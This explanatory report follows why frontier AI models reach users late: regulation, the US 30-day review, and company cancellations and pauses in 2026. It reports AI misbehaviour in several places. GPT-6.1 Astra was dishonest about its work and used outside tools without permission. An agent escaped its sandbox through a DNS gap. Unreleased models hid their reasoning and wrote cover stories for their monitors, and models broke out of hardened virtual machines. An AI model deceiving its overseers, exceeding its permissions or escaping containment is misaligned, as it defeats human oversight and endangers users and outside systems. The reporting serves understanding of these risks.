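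Missing documents haven't kept models off the market either. The Act also requires a public summary of each model's training data. When enforcement began in August 2026, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reported that 20 summaries had yet to be published.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on digital trade, calls it the first enforceable US system of rules aimed specifically at the most powerful models. Developers must publish their safety protocols, as well as a report on each new frontier model by the day they release it. They must report serious incidents within 15 days. Large developers must also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every quarter. A company that already writes a system card has most of what the release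 report requires, so the law should add little or no time before release.

New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, so it hasn't yet applied to any release. Developers will have to register with the state and report incidents within 72 hours.

China requires companies to register AI services before offering them to the public. The James Madison Institute, an American think tank that warns against vetting models before release, argues that registration has become a form of licensing and that the Chinese government "holds veto power over what AI products its citizens can access". The requirement is a real barrier to release, but how long registration takes is poorly documented. The wait is also hard for outsiders to see, because a company can register before it announces a model. Moonshot opened online access to Kimi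 K3 on the day it announced the model, so any delay from registration came earlier.

### Which models reached Europe late

The best evidence on delays between countries comes from GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy. It collected data on 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It compared their availability in the EU and the UK with their availability in the US, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each difference.

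In the EU, 11% of the releases came late or not at all, compared with 7% in the UK. Those percentages are about 41 and 26 releases, which together almost match the 68 cases whose causes GovAI assessed. GovAI therefore seems to have counted a model twice if it was late in both places.

GovAI attributes 56 of the 68 cases, or 82%, mainly to regulation. Nine had other main causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product, and three are unexplained. Data protection law was the most important regulatory barrier, particularly its limits on training with personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video seem to have had more trouble than those that handle text. The UK's data protection law is broadly similar to the EU's, but GovAI thinks the EU enforced its version more aggressively and took longer to clarify how it applied to language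 models.

GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any release. This finding is only a limited defence of the Act, because its rules for general-purpose models applied only in the last ten months of the period studied and weren't yet enforceable.

GovAI's summary gives the length of only one delay, the 71 days that EU users waited for the Claude 3 Opus web app. At the time, the model ranked first on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. But European developers could build on the model as soon as American developers could. UK users never had to wait for the top-ranked model. The 11% is hard to interpret without the lengths of the other delays, because it counts a model released a week late the same as one that was never released.

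The figure also gives a company's best model and a minor release the same weight. Meta raises the average, with about 26% of its releases late or missing in the EU and 15% in the UK. GovAI calls its judgements about causes tentative. It had to rely on public explanations, and a company may prefer blaming a regulator to admitting that its product wasn't ready.

GovAI's comparison with the US also misses any rule that delays a model everywhere. If a company postponed a worldwide launch by two weeks to finish its EU documents, GovAI would record no delay. The delays it does record don't lengthen the release gap, which ends when the model is generally released in its first country.

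*Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) quotes John Lidiard, a co-author of the study, who wants policymakers to take such delays into account when they design AI rules. But delays became less common over the eight years, and in the first five months of 2026 GovAI found no publicly released model that reached the EU or UK late. It concluded that American national security policy might now be the greater obstacle for Europeans.

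### Thirty days for the US government

The US government was testing frontier models by agreement well before it had a formal process. On 5 May 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it had with OpenAI and Anthropic. The center had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, according to AI Central, a newsletter. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the White House considered requiring evaluation before release. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, compared the idea to how the government approves drugs.

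President Trump chose a voluntary process instead, in an executive order he signed on 2 June. Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), officials develop classified tests of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a draft from May had allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry had pushed for 14.

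In the order, the 30 days come before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose and who get the model before the public does. Many summaries, such as *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* by Hayes, Jolson and colleagues, instead describe the period as 30 days before public release. A company that follows the whole sequence has a government review, then a limited release, then a general release. The order sets no length for the limited release and doesn't explain how the 30 days work for a company that skips that release.

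Whether this lengthens the release gap depends on when the review starts. The invented example from earlier had 30 days of post-training, 35 days of safeguard work and seven days for the launch decision, which made 72 days in all. Adding a 30-day government review gives these results:

| When the government review starts | Gap from the end of pretraining |
|---|---|
| When post-training ends | 72 days |
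| When the safeguards are finished | 102 days |
| When the safeguards are finished, with two weeks of partner access after the launch decision | 116 days |

In the first case, the review ends on day 60, while the company is still working on safeguards, so it does not delay the public release. Giving partners the model for 12 days would not delay it either.

The order allows an early start, because developers can ask the government about models still "under development". Tests of hacking ability don't need finished safeguards and may work better without them. But a review of the safeguards has to come late, and the government's objection to Claude Fable 5 concerned its safeguards.

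The law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to consider allowing for the 30 days in their release plans, and Hayes and colleagues warn business customers that new capabilities may reach them later. The advice is sensible, but it isn't evidence that the review has delayed any release.

Thirty days could also be too short. That is 20 to 22 weekdays, about the same as the EU Code's standard, but the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists an insufficient review period among the process's possible weaknesses, along with narrow criteria and developers who decline to take part.

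### Two interventions in June

The government intervened twice before it had worked out the details of the process. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the Commerce Department used its powers over exports to order the company to cut off foreign nationals from both Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss (2026). According to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), the department cited reports that users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and use it to create cyber threats, and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic withdrew the models for everyone, presumably because it couldn't reliably separate foreign users from American ones in that time.

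Both models returned on 1 July. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer about its secretive frontier AI* puts the length of the shutdown at 19 days. The shutdown didn't lengthen Fable 5's release gap, which had ended on 9 June, so it doesn't show up in a comparison of release dates. But users went without access for longer than some of the delays described earlier.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is a clearer case of a delay before release. OpenAI had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities in advance. On 26 June, at the government's request, it gave the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman called this a "limited preview instead of the open access launch we were planning on". According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Axios reported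 on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch. Tech Policy Press says the restricted period lasted two weeks.

The reason for those two weeks is unusually clear because, by Altman's account, OpenAI was ready to launch on 26 June. For most models, outsiders can't tell whether a company was waiting for a decision or still finishing the product. In the formula, the delay falls under D, which covers the launch decision and any wait after it, so faster testing or safeguard work wouldn't have shortened it. The total time from the end of training to release is unknown because OpenAI hasn't published when GPT-5.6 finished training.

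OpenAI went along with the request but objected to such government involvement becoming "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

These cases provide little evidence of how long a routine review takes. The administration finished the framework for reviews only in August and, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, had still not published it on 10 September. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* reports that only participating companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia, may see the details.

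Some of the framework's contents have leaked. Companies can submit closed models, whose weights they keep private, and nothing in the framework restricts open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Any delay therefore falls mostly on American companies with closed models. In a letter on 3 August, five Democratic senators had argued that unpredictable restrictions could drive customers to Chinese models, and had asked how the government would classify models and how a developer could appeal, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

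### Is this a licensing system?

The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models.

Adam Conner, of the left-leaning Center for American Progress, thinks the denial no longer matches what the government does. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, an October article for the legal website Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the current arrangement a "de facto" licensing system and points out that outsiders don't know which models it covers. He made the full argument in his August article for the Center, where he cited the order, the export controls on Anthropic, the request to OpenAI and the later approval of GPT-5.6, and wrote, "No single step creates a licensing regime, but together they amount to one." He thinks OpenAI's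 agreement was hardly voluntary because the government had forced a competitor to withdraw its models two weeks earlier.

Some on the right agree. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued on 26 June that the supposedly voluntary programme was a mandatory approval system, and that the treatment of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 had confirmed this.

Just Security, a legal website, notes that the president couldn't have imposed mandatory licensing through this order, because the order doesn't rest on any existing law that would allow it. Courts would quickly block an attempt. But the Commerce Department didn't need the order to act against Anthropic, because it already had export powers. The disclaimer limits only what officials can do under the order.

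A licence normally requires a company to get permission before it acts. Anthropic released Fable 5 without such permission and lost access to its own market three days later, which is closer to a veto after the fact. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticises this as the worst kind of licensing, arbitrary and without clear rules. A company planning a launch may find this harder to deal with than a formal licence, because it can't schedule around an unknown test. GPT-5.6 fits Conner's description better, since OpenAI waited for approval.

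"De facto licensing" is a fair description of what happened to OpenAI in June and July. It is harder to say whether it applies to later models, because the government may be approving each one or only running tests in parallel that never affect the launch date. The public record doesn't show which, since it lacks the framework's criteria and the dates of individual reviews. Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. His main objection is that one president can decide such things in secret, without Congress or the courts.

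### Models that stay inside the company

Most of these rules start to apply at release, or shortly before it. They therefore say much less about a model that a company uses for months before releasing it, or never releases. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* compares three laws and a bill that a US senator introduced in September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act:

| Law or bill | What applies to a model used only internally | Main gaps |
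|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | The general safety framework and reports of serious incidents | No Model Report until the model goes on the market |
| California's SB 53 | Quarterly risk summaries; incident reports within 15 days | Doesn't define "extensively", a key term for internal use; no register of developers |
| New York's RAISE Act | Quarterly risk summaries; incident reports within 72 hours | Leaves the same term undefined; registers developers but not their internal models |
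| Risk Evaluation Act (bill) | No enforcement before outside release | Regulators can demand code and weights, but must know which company to ask |

In California and New York, companies send summaries without the test data behind them, and nobody independently checks the summaries. Neither state's law specifies which changes to a model require a new report before the next regular one. This omission matters more for internal models, which developers can keep retraining and connecting to other systems without announcing a new version.

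According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, it is still unsettled whether the EU's AI Act covers internal use. One argument for coverage is that the Act applies to a company that puts an AI system into service for its own use. Another is that the Act can apply when people in the EU use the system's output, even if the system runs elsewhere.

The main arguments against applying the Act to internal use rest on two exemptions. The Act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research and development, and research and testing done before a product goes on the market. A company could argue that a model that helps design its successor fits either exemption. The word "solely" makes the first exemption hard to apply to a model that also answers customers' questions or that the company plans to sell. It is more plausible for a model that does only AI research, the internal use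 that worries many researchers most.

Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for 42 days before the company announced it, so the whole period could have fallen between two quarterly reports. If the June order had been in force and partners had received the model on the day of the announcement, a full 30-day government review would still have begun 12 days after staff started using it.

A rule could instead apply when a company starts using AI to build its next model. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes an October proposal along these lines from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group. It would require companies to tell the government how they use AI to develop new models. This could reveal important internal use long before a release date exists, though officials would still need a way to check what companies told them.

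## September to December 2026: companies cancel and postpone releases

In June, OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 because the US government asked it to. In September it cancelled a release on its own initiative, and by the end of November Anthropic had paused general releases. Both companies also stopped or postponed some training. Several news reports did not distinguish between the training delays and the release delays.

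### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI was releasing models quickly in September 2026, launching GPT-6 Astra and then two related models, Sol and Luna (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). It planned to add GPT-6.1 Astra to ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October, but said on 28 September that it would not go ahead.

The Wall Street Journal reported the story first. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that GPT-6.1 Astra was better than OpenAI's earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done, and it continued tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when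 that might be unsafe.

The improvement and the second fault may have the same cause. Jain said in AP's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) that the model had become more persistent, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. A persistent model is more useful because it keeps going when it meets an obstacle, but it is also more likely to get round one that someone put there on purpose. Dishonesty makes this worse because a user who gets a false account of the work can't find and undo the unauthorised step.

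GPT-6.1 Astra failed its tests when OpenAI already had a launch month in mind. In the formula from the first section, this is the case where evaluation finds a serious fault and the company has to go back to post-training. By comparison, Anthropic's hold on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025 ended after about a week of tests, which the model passed.

### Delayed or scrapped?

AP wrote that OpenAI was "delaying" the model, while Zeff wrote that it was "scrapping" the release. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026), citing The New York Times, also described a cancellation.

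"Scrapped" is the better word for this version of the model. According to Zeff, OpenAI intended to work on the safety of future, more capable models instead of repairing this one, and its next Astra release was GPT-6.2. *OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra After Safety Tests Find Deception* (Davis, 2026), a short summary of the Journal's report, adds that the company would use the same base model for further research. If so, OpenAI cancelled one post-trained version and kept the pretrained model.

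OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, 34 to 63 days after the cancellation, depending on the exact date. Users had not expected a release before October, so they waited at most two months longer, and possibly only days, for a later version than the one cancelled.

In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI reports that its new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks, but that in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work. This is close to the honesty problem Jain had described, though OpenAI compared the new models with GPT-6 Astra, not with the cancelled model.

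It is not known whether GPT-6.2 Astra came from the same pretraining as GPT-6.1. If it did, the gap between the end of its pretraining and its release includes the whole failed attempt to release GPT-6.1 Astra. The gap between its final checkpoint and its release could still be very short. Any later dataset that covers only released models will omit GPT-6.1 Astra.

### OpenAI's pauses in training

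Three days before the cancellation, OpenAI had stopped training its latest models for the second time in three months.

The first halt followed the July break-in at Hugging Face. On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning on its "latest deployment models" for two weeks while it tightened and tested its research environments. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold longer, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. Tests had also indicated that the upcoming Astra model might have hacking abilities that OpenAI classes as "critical".

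OpenAI announced the second halt on 25 September, hours after disclosing incidents from the summer (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). AI agents searching US government websites had gone beyond their instructions, and in one case had reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet.

The Beijing business newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that OpenAI's own document on the pause described a different, more recent incident. On 20 September, an agent was working on a search task in a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. The agent found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, and used it to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring software raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received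 it three minutes later. OpenAI blocked the route in two ways and decided to begin a new training run, with more measures to keep the model to its task, instead of restarting the affected one.

The pause covered training, evaluation and any use of the newest models with tools. ChatGPT and OpenAI's developer service continued as usual. The company promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and expected to "hit pause" again.

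Four weeks later, on 23 October, OpenAI described its new defences in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. It had built offline environments for training and testing, and had used its strongest models to attack the barriers around those environments. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines (simulated computers meant to contain whatever runs on them), new routes to the internet, and ways to communicate between tasks OpenAI had tried to isolate from each other. The post also discusses resuming frontier training, but the exact length of the pause is unclear.

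How much such a pause lengthens the release gap depends on how far along a model is. Reinforcement learning is part of post-training, so stopping it for two weeks can add as much as two weeks to the gap measured from the end of pretraining, but adds nothing to the gap measured from the final checkpoint. Stopping evaluation can lengthen both. If pretraining hasn't begun, the pause only delays its start. The pause did not prevent a November launch, but it may have delayed some of OpenAI's releases more than others, because the company probably had models at more than one of these stages on 25 September.

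### Amodei's case for slowing down

On 1 September, Mills and Sabin (2026) reported that Anthropic had paused some of its AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions, although the company had said earlier that it wouldn't need to pause if its safety guardrails were followed. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work, according to 北京商报.

Less than two weeks later, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the whole industry should slow down. First, he said AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. Second, he was alarmed by how persistently the agents that attacked Hugging Face had worked together. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of more capable agents could take over much of the internet's infrastructure.

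He proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, democratic countries and their AI companies would agree on common standards and limits, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

Amodei defined pacing as companies taking enough time to align and safeguard their models, with outside evaluators confirming the result. He was not asking for a halt. Much of that work falls between training and release. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because nobody could have learned much about dangerous agents from the models of the time, but he believed that with current models an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

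Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted Amodei's point that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but questioned whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. He noted that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown could protect the leading company's position if that company helps write the terms. That is a good reason to have someone else set them, but we can't infer from it whether a slowdown would reduce the risk.

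### What employees told Axios

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) described debates inside the two companies, citing more than two dozen people familiar with them. These sources said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. In internal tests the models had been difficult or impossible to contain. Some of the most advanced had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

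The employees disagreed about what to do. Some thought the problem was fixable. The options under discussion included stopping releases of frontier models and using them only inside the companies, or no longer training new ones. Several employees feared that executives would put profit first.

Anonymous accounts can't show how many employees share this view, and worried employees have more reason to talk to a reporter. But there is public evidence that the unreleased models are very capable. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

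OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." METR holds the same view, and what happened at Hugging Face is consistent with it. If a company used its least trusted models only internally, its staff would still work with them every day.

### Anthropic's four measures

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed principles for a law and listed steps that Anthropic had already taken. Four of them concern timing:

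| Measure | What it delays | Direct effect on the release gap |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of the next model moves from November to January or later | The start of training | None |
| General release of new frontier models waits for better misuse classifiers | Release | Lengthens it |
| Full internal deployment of one model waited for more testing and stronger controls | Wide use by staff | None |
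| A trial 14-day wait before a new frontier model helps to make later models more capable | Some research uses | None |

Anthropic's six-week delay applies to pretraining, and its pause in general releases has no set length, but reporters confused the two. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes the relevant passages accurately but describes a single six-week delay that affects a model's public release and its use by employees.

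Anthropic postponed pretraining its next frontier Claude model by at least six weeks to improve the security of its model weights and the "quality of its alignment" (quoted in Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if he wasn't satisfied by January. The delay might even shorten that model's release gap, if Anthropic uses the six weeks to work on safeguards that would otherwise have held up the launch.

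**General release.** This is the only one of the four that directly lengthens the release gap. Anthropic found that its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. The pause had already delayed some launches. Safeguards (S in the formula) are now the longest step, so faster evaluation or cheaper serving would not bring the release forward.

Better classifiers would solve a narrower problem than the one Mills's sources described. They can stop a customer from using a model to plan an attack, but they do much less about a model that deceives its own developers. If such deception is what worries Anthropic's staff, the company will still have to decide whether to release the model after it finishes the classifiers.

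Anthropic limited staff use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. In February it had set aside 24 hours for the equivalent check on Mythos Preview, and the worst problems emerged only afterwards, when staff used the model. A longer check should catch more of these problems, but it may also postpone the discovery of faults that appear only in daily work, which could indirectly delay the release.

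According to Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make later models more capable. Safety and security work can go ahead during the wait. The rule doesn't stop Anthropic from selling the model during that time, but Anthropic would have an unusual reason to delay the release: a rival could buy access on the first day and use the model for such research before Anthropic did.

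The rule's effect depends on how it defines the end of training, and the lack of a clear end point also makes release gaps hard to measure. Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview before its final checkpoint existed. If the 14 days start at the final checkpoint and earlier checkpoints are exempt, researchers could use a nearly finished model for weeks before the wait begins. The rule would be much stricter if the wait applied to every checkpoint that advances the frontier.

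### A wait written into law

Amodei wants a longer version of this wait to become law. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) gives his figure as 60 to 90 days. In the essay, he proposes a period "set at perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", which a government agency could increase substantially. During that time, a company could not use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models.

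The purpose is to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors, and those build theirs, without human involvement or understanding. He says AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon.

The law, like Anthropic's 14 days, would not require a company to delay release, so the company could offer the model to the public on the first day. The law might even encourage earlier releases, since one reason to keep a new model private is to use it for research on the next one, and the law would prevent that for two or three months anyway.

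Two of Amodei's other proposals could lengthen the release gap. He wants mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and he wants the government to be able to block any release, internal training or internal deployment that poses an unacceptable risk. He asks for a well-defined process to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Critics had complained of such calls when the Commerce Department acted against Fable 5 in June.

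### How much time the delays buy

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies "are rarely more than a few months apart", according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, gets a far smaller number. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used his group's mathematical model to estimate how much later two milestones would arrive. One is an AI system that fully automates AI research, and the other is a system that can do nearly all white-collar work. His median estimates are:

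| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60-to-90-day legal wait, from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

He estimates that the six-week delay to pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low.

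The effect is small because Anthropic is not stopping its research. Its staff can keep improving their methods until January, so the postponed run should produce a better model than it would have in November. However, the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from capability teams to safety and related work, which could slow that research somewhat.

Amodei and Lifland are measuring different things, and both could be right. A six-week delay could erase a large part of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI and still make almost no difference to when anyone first builds a dangerous system. Neither figure matters much for the release gap. Lifland's is more relevant to Amodei's stated purpose for the delay, which is to make the technology safer, but it is a rough guess. Lifland says the uncertainty is high, and the estimate for the legal wait rests on the generous assumption that the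 rule covers every incremental improvement to a model.

Lifland still welcomes the 14-day wait, partly as practice for longer ones. His larger disagreement is about the goal. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible while trying to negotiate the agreement. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely.

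### Promises a company can withdraw

All four of Anthropic's measures are voluntary. Parekh notes that Amodei presents them as experiments rather than permanent commitments, although Amodei hopes to formalise them over time.

Anthropic has withdrawn this kind of promise before. In February 2026 it removed its unilateral pause commitments from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The organisers of a public statement by the Center for AI Safety cited that decision on 18 November when they called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). Anthropic published the first version of the policy in September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023) and issued three revisions between late April and early July 2026. Revisions don't necessarily weaken a policy, but a company can change rules it wrote itself if following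 them becomes expensive.

Other critics object that Anthropic is still racing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reads Amodei as admitting that the company races to superintelligence so it can lead a "Race to the Top" on safety. On this reading, Anthropic's example pushes rivals to compete on both superintelligence and safety. Mowshowitz considers this a bad tradeoff because he believes Anthropic's idea of good safety practice is badly inadequate.

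Amodei writes that being ahead gives Anthropic more influence over how others behave, but acknowledges that it also speeds up the field. He responds that a safety practice spreads when job candidates tell other companies they chose Anthropic because of it, and that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. He says the company would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. Its spokesperson told Axios that Anthropic "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us".

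Anthropic's record partly supports Amodei. The company held back its first Claude model in 2022 and lost its chance to lead in consumer AI, and the paused releases of autumn 2026 must be reducing its sales. This answers the charge that Anthropic won't accept losses, but not the charge that it alone decides when to stop accepting them. Amodei concedes much of the second charge by asking for a law, and the lengths of the two waits illustrate the problem. He recommends 60 to 90 days when every company has to comply, but has adopted 14 days when only Anthropic does. Reuters attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors.

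Until there is a law, the best outside check is the first step of Amodei's September plan. According to Johnson, Anthropic has begun to give evaluators from METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture "employee-like access". Part of their job is to verify that the company keeps its commitments. They could find out if researchers used a new model on day ten, or if the company declared its classifiers ready too early, but they have no power to stop a release.

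## Will competition and AI automation shorten the gap?

According to Reuters, pressure from investors and competitors explains why Anthropic's own wait is only 14 days. The same pressure should shorten release gaps, since customers don't pay for a model until they can use it. AI systems that take over some of the work between training and release should shorten the gaps further. But automated research could also give one company a large lead, which would reduce its need to release quickly.

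### Why a long hold is expensive

In a 2026 post about what people inside AI companies know, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research wrote that OpenAI's lead has shrunk considerably since it held GPT-4 for seven months before release. He thinks the company "probably can't afford to sit on a leading model for seven months anymore".

Suppose a company's nearest rival is three months behind and releases each model as soon as it is trained. If the company holds its best model for seven months, the rival can sell an equally good one for the last four of those months. If the company holds it for only one month, it loses some early sales but then has two months in which nobody else has anything as good.

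Shlegeris offers little evidence that gaps have already become shorter. He writes that companies now tend to release models fairly quickly "after they finish training and evaluations", but this leaves out the time spent on evaluation, which can take up much of the gap. A company could release a model days after its last test and still have finished pretraining five months earlier. He also wrote this before OpenAI and Anthropic cancelled or paused releases in the autumn.

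He expects the pressure to weaken if one company pulls ahead, for example because its AI systems are speeding up its own research. A company confident of its lead has less reason to release its best model, so its products could fall further behind the models its staff use. Anthropic's pause in general releases fits this pattern, since at least one commentator thought the company was ahead at the time, but it fits equally well with Anthropic's own explanation that its misuse classifiers weren't good enough. How quickly Anthropic releases its models once the classifiers are ready would help distinguish between these explanations.

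Outsiders may learn less from a release than they used to, even when it comes quickly. Shlegeris notes that companies increasingly sell finished products, such as research assistants and programming agents, in which customers can't easily see what the underlying model is doing.

### Two and a half months of inside information

Shlegeris's post also estimates how useful it would be to know what employees of a frontier AI company know. His median guess is that taking a job at one and learning this would help him make AI go well as much as seeing now everything he would know 2.5 months later. He isn't very sure of this figure, though company staff he asked gave a similar answer. It is easy to mistake for an estimate of the gap between training and release.

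The figure depends on what Shlegeris already knows. He talks to researchers at these companies and hears rumours, so someone without his contacts would probably gain more from the job.

Most of the value also comes from things other than unreleased models. Shlegeris puts the most weight on how companies train their models to behave well, how they fix alignment problems and how trustworthy their leaders are. Some of this never becomes public. He ranks early knowledge of a model's capabilities second, and doubts that employees now get it much sooner than outsiders. Even if companies released every model the day they finished it, employees would still know a good deal that he doesn't, and his estimate might hardly change.

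### What 25 researchers expected

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations. Twenty of them clearly addressed whether companies would publicly release models that can meaningfully speed up AI research. Ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on factors such as the company's culture or government intervention.

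A larger number in the study, 17 of all 25 participants, expected advanced coding or research abilities to be "increasingly reserved for internal use" at companies or governments. This is a weaker prediction, because a company could sell most of its models and still reserve more of its best ones.

The researchers gave these reasons:

| Expected outcome | Reason | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Selling the model would help competitors | 12 |
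| Internal use | Scarce computing power is worth more in research | 10 |
| Internal use | Others could copy the model or misuse it | 6 |
| Public release | Companies need revenue and investment | 10 |
| Public release | Governments might intervene | 7 |
| Public release | Some companies' culture or business model favours it | 6 |
| Public release | Outside customers have expertise the company lacks | 4 |
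| Public release | Secrets leak or others rediscover them | 3 |

Companies may have financial reasons both to keep a new model to themselves and to release it. One researcher suggested that $100,000 of computing might replace $1,000,000 of AI researchers' salaries. If that were generally true, a company would have to charge customers ten times the cost of the computing to do as well as it would by using the model itself. A startup founder replied, in effect, that research alone can't sustain these companies, because they have to raise perhaps another $20 billion every year and investors want to see revenue grow.

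A company can do some of both by selling a weaker model distilled from the one it keeps.

These proportions don't represent the opinion of AI researchers in general. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, chose many of them because they had written about automated research, and found others through personal contacts. They used Claude to sort the answers into categories. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, before much of the current evidence was available.

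Since then, companies have sold models that are useful for AI research. OpenAI, for example, sells Codex, which its own researchers use. The ten researchers who expected internal use were wrong if they meant that companies would sell no such models. They may still be right about the strongest models, given what employees told Axios in November about the unreleased ones.

### Which steps AI already speeds up

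OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how the company's researchers use AI agents. Between January and August, the researchers used agents more in all six categories of their work: deciding what to do, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Use for technical help and for monitoring training runs increased notably, while high-level planning remained a tiny part of the agents' output. Attendance fell at several teams' sessions for helping colleagues with failed experiments, and one team stopped holding them.

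The agents still needed a researcher to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI expects that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks.

Two months later, OpenAI published estimates of how often agents finish a task with no human intervention at all, which EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports:

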